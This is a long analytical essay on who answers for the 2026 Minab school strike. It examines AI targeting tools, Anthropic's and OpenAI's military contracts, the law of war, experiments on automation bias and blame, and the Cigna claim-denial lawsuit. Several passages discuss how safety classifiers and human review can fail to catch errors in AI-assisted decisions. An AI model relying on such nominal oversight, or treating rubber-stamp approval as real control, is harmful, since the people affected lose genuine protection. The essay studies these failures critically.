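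But no public evidence shows that Maven proposed or ranked the school, that Claude summarised anything about it, or that the approving officer saw either system's output. Klare writes that Central Command's preliminary assessment described the school as part of an AI-generated target list, yet he also calls AI's role in the strike unclear. The system's logs, if it kept them, could probably settle the question.

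### Where the inquiry stands

On 10 March, the White House said the Pentagon would release a full report. By 11 March, investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible for the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. It also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review.

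President Trump's statements did not follow the evidence. He first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks, and in the summer he said, "I don't think it was us." Hegseth said the Pentagon's report on the strike would come out "when the appropriate time is right." In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a measure to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he handed it over (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

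In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect the release of the Minab school report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months (relayed in Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). By early December, there was still no news of a release. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details within a month.

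More than nine months after the strike, the Pentagon has not publicly named anyone who approved the target or explained what that person saw. It knows who made the decision but will not discuss it, so the claim that a human made it is a poor substitute for an explanation.

### The duty to take feasible precautions

The law of war requires more than a person's approval of a strike. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires everyone who plans an attack or decides to launch it to take every feasible step to check that the target is military. The United States never joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this rule as binding custom. Another provision requires attackers to presume that a school is civilian if they are in doubt.

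What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. The Patriot crew who faced the Tornado had about a minute and poor equipment. The building in Minab could not move, and the military had years to look at commercial satellite images that showed its conversion. Just Security finds such old data difficult to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible. The need for surprise may have justified hitting the naval base in the first hours of the war, but it did not justify leaving the neighbouring building unchecked beforehand.

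The American reading of the law gives the last approver some protection because it accepts attacks based on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. A commander whose file described a military building, and whose staff and lawyers had cleared it, might meet that standard. The belief is much harder to call reasonable for the institution as a whole, which held the 2019 note and had years of warnings about its records. A duty that covers planners also extends beyond the last approver. Just Security places the burden of verification on targeting officers, lawyers and the commander, and notes that the duty of "constant care" for civilians applies throughout planning.

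One objection to extending the duty to the institution is that, if feasibility depends on resources, an army could reduce its obligations by dismissing the people who check targets. The best answer is that staffing and tempo are themselves decisions about how to attack. A planner who knows that one person now does the work of ten can strike fewer places in the first wave, or start with those checked recently. It would be strange if the law required care from an officer with a file but not from the officials who decided how many files there would be and who would read them.

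Marta Bo, who disputed Heller's view of responsibility gaps, extends the duty to the people who set up the software. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), she writes that planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses and have it flag old data. She argues that if they used such a platform and let it run on outdated data, that failure would itself breach the duty. She adds that human error was probably the main cause here. By her argument, someone can be held responsible for how the software was set up, even when the software produces the recommendation.

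A breach has consequences for the state even if nobody committed a crime. Human Rights Watch writes that a government must investigate, compensate victims and prosecute where appropriate. Its Washington director, Sarah Yager, rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake". Because the duty to compensate does not depend on identifying one guilty officer, it is better suited than criminal law to an error shared by several offices.

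Individual punishment is harder, because the known facts do not show the intent a war-crimes charge would usually require. Just Security therefore points to Article 92 of the US military's criminal code, which covers dereliction of duty. A prosecutor would have to prove that a person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the person meant to hit a school.

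This route is realistic but seriously limited, because Article 92 covers only uniformed service members. It could be used against a targeting officer who copied an old label, but not against the Defense Secretary who cut the staff, a civilian official who let the new database run late, or a contractor. If a court-martial were the only consequence, that officer, like Vasquez, could be partly at fault and still become a moral crumple zone.

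### "A human makes the final decision"

In a Bloomberg interview that The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reported in June, Amodei called the deaths "a really terrible thing to happen" and said Anthropic had no access that would show exactly how the military used its models. But he thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that "a human makes the final decision", and so had not broken the company's policies. Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) quotes the remark as "a human made that final call, not Claude".

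The Next Web objects that these statements conflict, because someone who does not know how the military used Claude cannot know whether the military kept to the principle. More charitably, Amodei may have meant that military rules require human approval of every strike and that he had no reason to think anyone had broken them. But on that basis, an outsider like him could know at most that a person was formally in charge. He could not know whether that person had a recent image, enough time or any reason to doubt the file.

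The principle is also a weak safeguard against this type of error. Even if the military had followed it perfectly, and an officer had looked at the target, understood that the choice was theirs and approved it, the record would still have been wrong and the school still hit. Human approval does guard against other dangers, such as software launching a strike that no officer wanted, and it ensures that somebody subject to military law made the choice. A company can reasonably insist on it for those reasons, but Amodei offered it in answer to questions about a strike that, by his own account, it had failed to prevent.

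Amanda Klasing of Amnesty said Amodei was "quick to shift blame to the military", and in particular to an unnamed human. Her complaint about blaming the military seems a little unfair, since nearly all the evidence points to the military and Klasing herself says that it failed to take feasible precautions whether or not it used AI. Her complaint about the unnamed human is stronger, because nobody can question an unnamed person about what the file showed or how long the review took, and Amodei could not say who it was.

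His statement settles who should answer for the decision afterwards, but preventing the deaths required control beforehand. The person who made the final call may properly have to explain the approval, but that control lay largely with the people who could update the record, connect the databases, order the vetting or slow the campaign. They are human too, so "a human is responsible" is true of Minab, but it does not single out the person who made the final call.

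### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day before the Minab strike, though there is no public evidence that its models played any part in the strike. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, named "human responsibility for the use of force" as one of the company's most important safety principles and said the agreement included it, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

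The wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is narrower than that phrase. The Pentagon may use the system for all lawful purposes, but may not let it direct autonomous weapons on its own where a law, a regulation or the department's own policy "requires human control", or make other high-stakes decisions for which the same authorities require human approval. The clause therefore only repeats existing requirements for human control, and the department can rewrite any that come from its own policy.

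OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. In the published extract, the sentence on testing weapons cites a directive dated January 2023, but the sentence on human control gives no date. Other parts of the contract may support OpenAI's reading, but the company has not released them. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that only publishing the contract would clear up such doubts.

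These terms would not have covered a case like Minab either. Maven is a decision-support system and a human approves its targets, so an officer who relied on an outdated record would not have violated any of the terms. OpenAI's three "red lines" concern mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. None of them sets a minimum review time or requires current data.

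OpenAI keeps some technical control. It runs its models in its own cloud setup, surrounds them with a "safety stack" that includes automated classifiers, and has engineers with security clearance working with the government. The company says this lets it verify independently that the Pentagon is respecting the red lines. But TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026) reports that days after the announcement, Altman told employees that operational decisions were entirely the military's responsibility. Both statements can be true, because a classifier might detect a forbidden category of use, such as surveillance of Americans, but be unable to identify a building in a permitted target file as a school.

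A good argument for Altman's division of labour is that decisions to use force should belong to officers who answer to an elected government, and that a company able to veto strikes would hold a power no voter gave it. But the arrangement then depends on the military doing its part. A former Pentagon official asked The Intercept whether a one-star general could report misuse of OpenAI's systems without the Defense Secretary reassigning them. If a general could not, the contract has given responsibility to people who are not free enough from pressure to provide oversight.

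### What a supplier without access can do

Amodei's best defence is that Anthropic could not supervise decisions it could not see. This is a sound reason not to blame Anthropic for the approval of one building as a target, because it neither controlled the choice nor knew about it, and the conditions for fair blame must apply to companies as well as soldiers.

The defence is weaker for decisions made before the sale. A supplier knows then that it will have little access afterwards, and it decides what to test, which weaknesses to disclose and which records to require. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Trump ordered agencies to stop using it. The order came hours before the strikes on Iran, but Claude was too deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems to remove quickly. Anthropic was willing to lose the government's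 business over those two limits, so it could also have asked for a record of how its model contributed to strikes that killed civilians.

Palantir was more directly involved, because it made the system officers used to plan the attacks. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Since the strike, it has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags errors that human reviewers missed. By November it was promoting its work on civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

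Palantir added the new feature within months of the strike, so it could probably have added it before. That does not prove Palantir was negligent. American courts generally refuse to treat a later repair as proof of earlier fault, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix things. It is less clear who should have asked for the feature. The Pentagon wrote the requirements, Palantir knew the product, and the staff who expected Maven to flag old data seem to have believed that somebody had already arranged for it to do so.

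The Pentagon has defended keeping suppliers at a distance on security grounds. After its dispute with Anthropic, it designated the company a supply-chain risk and argued in court that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court accepted that argument by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, although a court in California had found a parallel designation to be unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, because a commander needs to know that a model will not change or stop working during an operation.

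But this argument concerns suppliers' influence, and Anthropic or an independent inspector could be given the logs of a completed strike without gaining any influence over the next one. The argument also strengthens the case against the Pentagon's silence, because if suppliers must not control how the military uses their models, the Pentagon has both that control and the duty to explain how it was used.

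### Baker's warning about blaming the AI

In a Guardian essay summarised by Longreads (2026), Kevin T. Baker argues that asking whether Claude selected the school obscures the more important question of how people built the process. Most critics of the claim that a human is responsible have nearly the opposite worry, that it lets the technology and its makers off too lightly. The military has long tried to shorten the "kill chain", the steps between detecting something and destroying it. Baker sees this as people choosing to remove human decisions from the process, which leaves ample room for error.

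Baker borrows from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, whose 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* examined how formal procedures conceal the work behind their results. Baker writes that plans "always look complete afterward". The target package presented the school as a military facility, and a reader would have found nothing in it to show that an analyst had once written otherwise. On this view, it is dangerous to give a hurried reviewer a file that looks complete, whether a person or a program assembled it.

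The evidence so far largely supports Baker. People left the record unchanged, failed to connect the databases, cut the civilian-harm staff and ordered a very large first wave. An inquiry limited to finding a faulty model might clear Claude and miss all of this. Blaming the AI would then focus attention on whatever was closest to the disaster, as blaming the pilot did in press coverage of Air France Flight 447.

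His argument should not rule out a role for AI, however. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven absorbed the old label and passed it on with "a false aura of analytical confidence". If staff skipped checks because they expected the software to make them, the human decisions that Baker wants examined include how the Pentagon introduced Maven and what Palantir and the Pentagon told users about its limits. According to The Decoder, Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer now at Georgetown University, told The Wall Street Journal that the safeguards meant to make people review AI output critically were "underinvested in".

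Amnesty and Baker both want investigators to examine the people who prepared the strike as well as whoever approved it, though their objections differ. Amnesty objects that Amodei refers to a human without saying who it was, while Baker objects to the obsession with the machine that has been named.

### The September hearing

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) brought these arguments to Congress on 16 September 2026. The commission is a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation. The hearing notice listed accountability, the protection of civilians and the loss of meaningful human control among the concerns. The witnesses included Klasing of Amnesty, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment.

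Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the commission human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. They feared that the systems would produce targets faster than people could verify them. This concern goes further than the usual demand for a human in the loop, since Maven already had one. It only partly fits Minab. The record had been wrong for about ten years, and a slower campaign might have used it too, though somebody would have had more opportunity to check the record.

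Feldstein told Newsweek in November that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Iran was still fighting nearly nine months after the first wave. The usual defence of hurried review is that delay gets people killed or loses wars. If Feldstein is right, that defence needs evidence, which the Pentagon has not supplied.

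The commission heard from five witnesses, none of whom represented the Pentagon, Palantir or Anthropic. They could explain why a human's approval might mean little, but nobody present could say who had approved the strike on the school or what that person had known.

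## Experiments on how people supervise AI and who gets blamed

Witnesses at the September hearing feared that people would approve AI-generated targets without checking them. Real incidents are poor evidence about whether they would, because nobody can rerun the drive in Tempe with a different driver or the Lavender reviews with more time. In an experiment, researchers decide when the machine is wrong, change one condition and count how often people notice. Most of the volunteers have never supervised a weapon or a test car, and their mistakes have no serious consequences. The results are therefore more reliable evidence of what improves or weakens oversight than of how often a trained crew would miss an error.

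### How often people catch the machine's errors

Few of these experiments involve soldiers, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some recommendations were wrong. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of about the same age who had done the same task in 2022, in Horowitz and Kahn's survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries.

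In the easier rounds, where the picture showed everything a person needed, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages are low partly because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

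Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets did respond sensibly to evidence, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%). Whether the adviser was a person or a machine made little difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% right in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, although five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Horowitz and Kahn's original survey found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger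 effect, in which people who know only a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

Overseers can also trust a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as averse to the algorithm.

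Still, wrongful rejections matter, because they can cancel the benefit of a human check. Suppose a system is wrong with probability *e*, and an overseer corrects a share *c* of its errors but also overrules a share *w* of its correct outputs. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, the check helps only when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

If the system is wrong 10% of the time and the overseer corrects half of its errors, she must overrule fewer than one in 18 correct outputs to improve the results. If it is wrong only 1% of the time, the limit is about one in 200. A well-meaning overseer can therefore make the results worse more easily when the system is more accurate.

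### Doctors with an AI adviser

Doctors also follow bad advice, even in their own field. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but the researchers also recorded a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning cases in which an expert gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. Half the images had a time limit, which did not make these reversals more frequent but did make the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied more heavily on the AI's estimates. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

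Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects in a study of mammogram reading. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

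| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the 7%, because that figure counts only reversals of a correct judgment, while some of Dratsch's radiologists would have misread the image without help. The AI's perfect run at the start may also have made them less vigilant, as long experience with a reliable system can do to real overseers. Even so, very experienced radiologists read fewer than half the images correctly when the AI was wrong, so a specialist's signature is weak evidence that anyone caught the error.

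Teaching people about AI's weaknesses does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on using and evaluating AI. All could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

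The trial attributes this difference to automation bias, but it had no group working without AI. A doctor who spotted every planted error and ignored the advice would still have had less help than one shown the correct diagnosis. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial cannot separate them.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors with similar training. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, although the margin of error runs from 1.4 to 13.9. Both groups had the same formal responsibility for their diagnoses, but one did better because it had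 a clue about which recommendations to doubt.

### Effort, expertise and overall accuracy

Some researchers think laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias because volunteers have no reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine gave online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, tasks such as predicting whether a criminal will reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their own job. However, Dratsch's radiologists showed the bias when reading mammograms, which is part of their job. Expertise and realistic tasks seem to reduce the bias, but not reliably.

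In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they corrected fewer wrong figures when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. An employer who demands a report for every override adds the same kind of extra work.

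People can still do better with AI than without it. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study in which AI raised 40 clinicians' accuracy at spotting torn knee ligaments from 87.2% to 96.4%. Researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. An older study, *Automation*, found that accuracy rose from 83.68% to 88.67% when people had an automated aid, although they also missed problems that the aid failed to flag. A hospital or an army can therefore show that people with AI outperform people alone. That is a good reason to use the AI, but it does not show that people catch the AI's mistakes, which the claim of human responsibility implies they do.

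### Does accountability make people check?

The experiments also bear on a practical defence of the claim that a human is ultimately responsible. Even if blaming the overseer is sometimes unfair, people who know they will have to answer for a decision may check it more carefully, which could save lives.

The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues have tested this idea since the 1990s and have also shown that automated aids can make people less watchful. Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment with 80 students in a basic flight simulator. When the automated aid failed, students who had it did far worse than those who relied on the instruments alone.

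In an earlier study by the same team, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less of the bias. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reviews two later experiments, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) and by Shah and Bliss (2017). In both, accountability reduced errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction from the machine. Shah and Bliss's experiment gives the finding some independent support, though Wilkins found only these two published studies on people supervising automation.

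Other results are less encouraging, and they suggest that the kind of accountability matters.

| What the researchers did or measured | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Felt accountability for accuracy or overall performance | Volunteers in the study by Burdick and colleagues | Less automation bias |
| Accountability that the researchers imposed | Pilots of highly automated aircraft | No significant effect |
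| The pilots' own sense of accountability | The same pilots | More checking and fewer errors |
| A reminder of responsibility for the final decision | People choosing job candidates with an AI tool | No help |
| The prospect of an interview afterwards | 40 players of a computer simulation | Different game scores, but no clear rise in readiness to justify decisions |

The study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues is the most troubling for defenders of the claim, because the claim is usually made about trained professionals like pilots. Perhaps the experiment could add little to the accountability the pilots already felt at work. The researchers found the link between pilots' sense of accountability and their checking only when they went back over the data. Feeling accountable may make pilots check more, or pilots who are already careful may just be more likely to feel accountable.

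The hiring experiment comes closest to testing the claim itself. BrainFacts reports that telling people the final decision was their responsibility did not help, but showing them a candidate's separate ratings instead of one overall score did. Being told that one is responsible is different from expecting to explain a decision to someone who will examine it. A reminder is free for an employer but seems to achieve almost nothing, whereas holding people accountable for getting the answer right did work.

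Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which found that accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide and do not know what their audience thinks. By that standard, declaring a human responsible after a disaster comes too late to have improved the decision. At work, people also usually know what their superiors want. The Lavender officers who heard demands for more targets would have satisfied their audience more easily by approving a name than by rejecting it.

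In the interview condition of the 40-player experiment, Wilkins tried to create accountability without a researcher in the room, since an authority figure had been present in earlier experiments. Half the players expected an interview about their decisions, and the researcher told the others that he was collecting no data. The groups differed on three of eleven measures, all of them scores or behaviour in the game. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the comparison group had been told that nobody was recording anything, which is rarely true at work.

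Laboratory experiments cannot reproduce a court-martial, a quota or a year of night shifts. A soldier who risks prison may check the machine's output more carefully than a student who expects a short interview, or may agree with it because that is easier to defend. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect of accountability lasts, since most experiments are short, whereas Vasquez, the Uber safety driver, had driven her route 73 times.

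Adding a colleague may help less than expected. In another experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that pairs missed unflagged problems and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. This casts some doubt on Uber's decision to restore a second operator, although a colleague in the next seat might still have discouraged Vasquez from streaming a show. In the same experiment, training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unflagged problems. This suggests that training may do little to prevent failures like the one at Minab, where staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old data.

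### When overseers feel responsible

An overseer can answer sincerely for a decision only if it feels like their own. *Don't blame me* tested how much choice this takes, and found that overseers without a real choice felt less knowledgeable and less of a cause. The 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound warned of trouble, such as strong wind or a low battery. When the video ended, six actions appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately, and participants had seven seconds to pick one.

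A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. One group had all six actions available, and the others had four, two or one. In each of the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the system and its developer were for that crash.

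People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, but the differences among those three groups were not significant. The effect was large. A rough calculation from the published test suggests that the number of options accounts for about a third of the variation in how responsible people felt, but only about 3% of the variation in how responsible they held the AI. The paper reports this smaller effect in its results but not in its abstract. Ratings of the developer did not change. Participants therefore felt less responsible without transferring much of that responsibility to anyone else, so the restriction created something like a responsibility gap, at least for them.

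The researchers conclude that a designer can safely remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. But nobody had a meaningful choice in the crash that participants were judging, because every action failed. People with two or more options still felt responsible for it, presumably because earlier rounds had always had a right answer. An employer could exploit this by giving overseers buttons that do nothing useful, and the overseers might then sincerely accept the blame. An operator's admission of responsibility is therefore poor evidence that the operator had any control.

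Participants also held the AI as responsible as its developer, and the paper infers from this that they treated it as a moral agent. That reads too much into the questionnaire, which asked whether "the system was responsible for the crash". People could agree with that and mean only that the system caused the crash, as a storm causes damage.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper on the same participants, shows why designers might restrict choice anyway. People given a single option, which was always correct, made better and faster decisions. They also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and both differences grew over the rounds. Cutting six options to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. So in this task, the restriction that prevented crashes also left people with nothing to decide. An overseer with only one option could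 not correct a real system that made mistakes. If the system were as reliable as the one in the experiment, it would be more honest to remove the overseer and have the system's operator answer for its crashes.

The participants were paid volunteers who had little reason to lie about a simulated crash. A real overseer facing dismissal or prosecution might deny responsibility despite privately feeling it.

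### Whom jurors blame

Outsiders' judgments of blame matter more in court. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery gave jury-eligible US adults short accounts in which an AI system handed a decision to a person and harm followed. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human who received the handover) to 100 (definitely the other party), with 50 meaning both equally.

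| Who received the handover | The other party | Participants | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | AI | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver | The AI's developers | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver | The company that created the AI | 30 | 15.4 |
| Judge | AI | 65 | 37.6 |
| Judge | Human expert | 65 | 46.8 |
| Judge, with no information about handovers | AI | 40 | 38.3 |
| Judge, with information about handovers | AI | 40 | 49.4 |

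The driving experiments used 16 accidents in a partly automated car. Avery varied how much recent practice the driver had, how hard the conditions were, and whether the accident came moments after the handover or at least half an hour later. Participants put most of the fault on the driver every time. Another 35 people answered questions about fault, causation, blame and legal liability, and their answers hardly differed across the four.

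Avery calls this pattern "fumble bias", but the driving results alone do not establish a bias, because some of the drivers may have deserved most of the blame. A driver who has had the wheel for half an hour may deserve more blame than one who gets it in torrential rain seconds before a crash. The more worrying result is that participants did not blame the other side more than the driver in any of the 16 accidents.

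The experiment with judges is better evidence, because Avery kept the mistake the same and changed only the adviser. In both versions, an adviser recommended bail of $40,000 for a Black defendant when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge agreed. The man spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped, and auditors later suspected racial bias. Participants put more of the fault on the judge when the adviser was an AI than when it was a human expert. The difference was a modest nine points, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in fifty. Both versions described the judge as ultimately responsible, which cannot explain the difference but may have increased the judge's share of the fault in both.

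Avery explains this by saying that people look for somebody capable of wrongdoing. Participants rated the judge's moral capacity at 63 out of 100 and the AI's at 18, and they tended to assign more fault to the one they rated higher. Elish had suggested that blaming the operator protects the technology, but Avery doubts that this motivates ordinary people, who have no stake in the technology's reputation. Both could be right, since a company that wants to protect its product may only need to point jurors towards a person they are already inclined to blame.

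A 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues suggests a limit to this inclination. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. If only one of them had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both had made mistakes, as the software and Vasquez did in the Tempe crash, participants blamed the machine less. People can blame a machine, but a human error seems to draw attention away from the machine.

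Information may counteract the bias. In Avery's last experiment, participants who read that handovers set people up to fail divided the fault almost equally between the judge and the AI. The text nearly gave them the conclusion, and opposing lawyers would dispute it in a real trial. Still, the Miami jury that heard evidence about Autopilot's design and marketing assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility, even though the driver had been reaching for his phone. Avery's participants had only a short description of each accident.

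An AI tool's output can become evidence that a radiologist was at fault. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to find against a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer if an AI tool had detected the abnormality than if the tool had missed it too. Telling jurors the tool's error rates made them more lenient. Judging the radiologist more harshly when the tool was right is reasonable up to a point, because a doctor who dismisses a correct warning has usually had a better chance to prevent the harm. But a warning from a tool that often raises false alarms is much less informative, and jurors who don't know the error rate can't tell whether the warning came from such a tool.

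This gives radiologists a reason to defer to the AI. No patient sues over the false alarms a radiologist correctly dismisses, but if she wrongly dismisses even one true alarm, the AI's warning becomes evidence against her. To protect herself, she may order more tests whenever the AI raises an alarm, even for patients she believes are healthy.

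## Laws and court rulings on whether a human really decided

Mock jurors who judge a radiologist assume that the radiologist made the diagnosis. In cases about insurance, credit and platform work, courts have had to ask whether the person named on a decision actually made it. The harm in these cases is an unpaid bill or a lost job rather than a death, but the people affected can sue, so judges have had to explain what a human decision requires.

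### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

US health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, but many states require a doctor to review the claim first. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had automated most of this review. Software called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna considered the test necessary. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

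According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that pace.

The scheme depended on the short review. A conventional denial, in which a nurse and a doctor read the file, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and expected to deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a doctor had examined each claim properly, the review would probably have cost more than it saved.

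Cigna rejects much of this account. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple sorting technology that uses no algorithms or AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Cigna says 94% of these claims are paid automatically. It also says that the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and that the treating doctor can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial.

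Much of this is a fair defence of the software. If the only issue is whether a diagnosis is on a published list, a computer can check that more consistently than a tired doctor. But that is an argument for letting software decide, and the patients who sued Cigna say their insurance plans promised that a medical director would make the decision.

### The lawsuit against Cigna

The patients sued in California in July 2023. Cigna argued that it had kept the promise because its doctors used PxDx. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm may make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". His test was who had determined that the treatment was unnecessary, and a doctor who merely releases the software's answer has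 not determined that. He held that Cigna's reading conflicted with the plain words of the plan, even if he gave the company the greatest possible latitude to interpret them.

The judge reached the same result under a California statute that allows only a licensed physician or other competent professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He added that, at 1.2 seconds a claim, the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. At this stage a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so although the ruling establishes a test, no court has yet found that Cigna's doctors failed it.

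Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because, according to Cigna, they could not point to anything in their plans that required the company to cover the treatments. The surviving claims concern how Cigna reviewed the treatments, and the patients want a court order making it change that process. A person can therefore have a right to a real decision without a right to the outcome they wanted.

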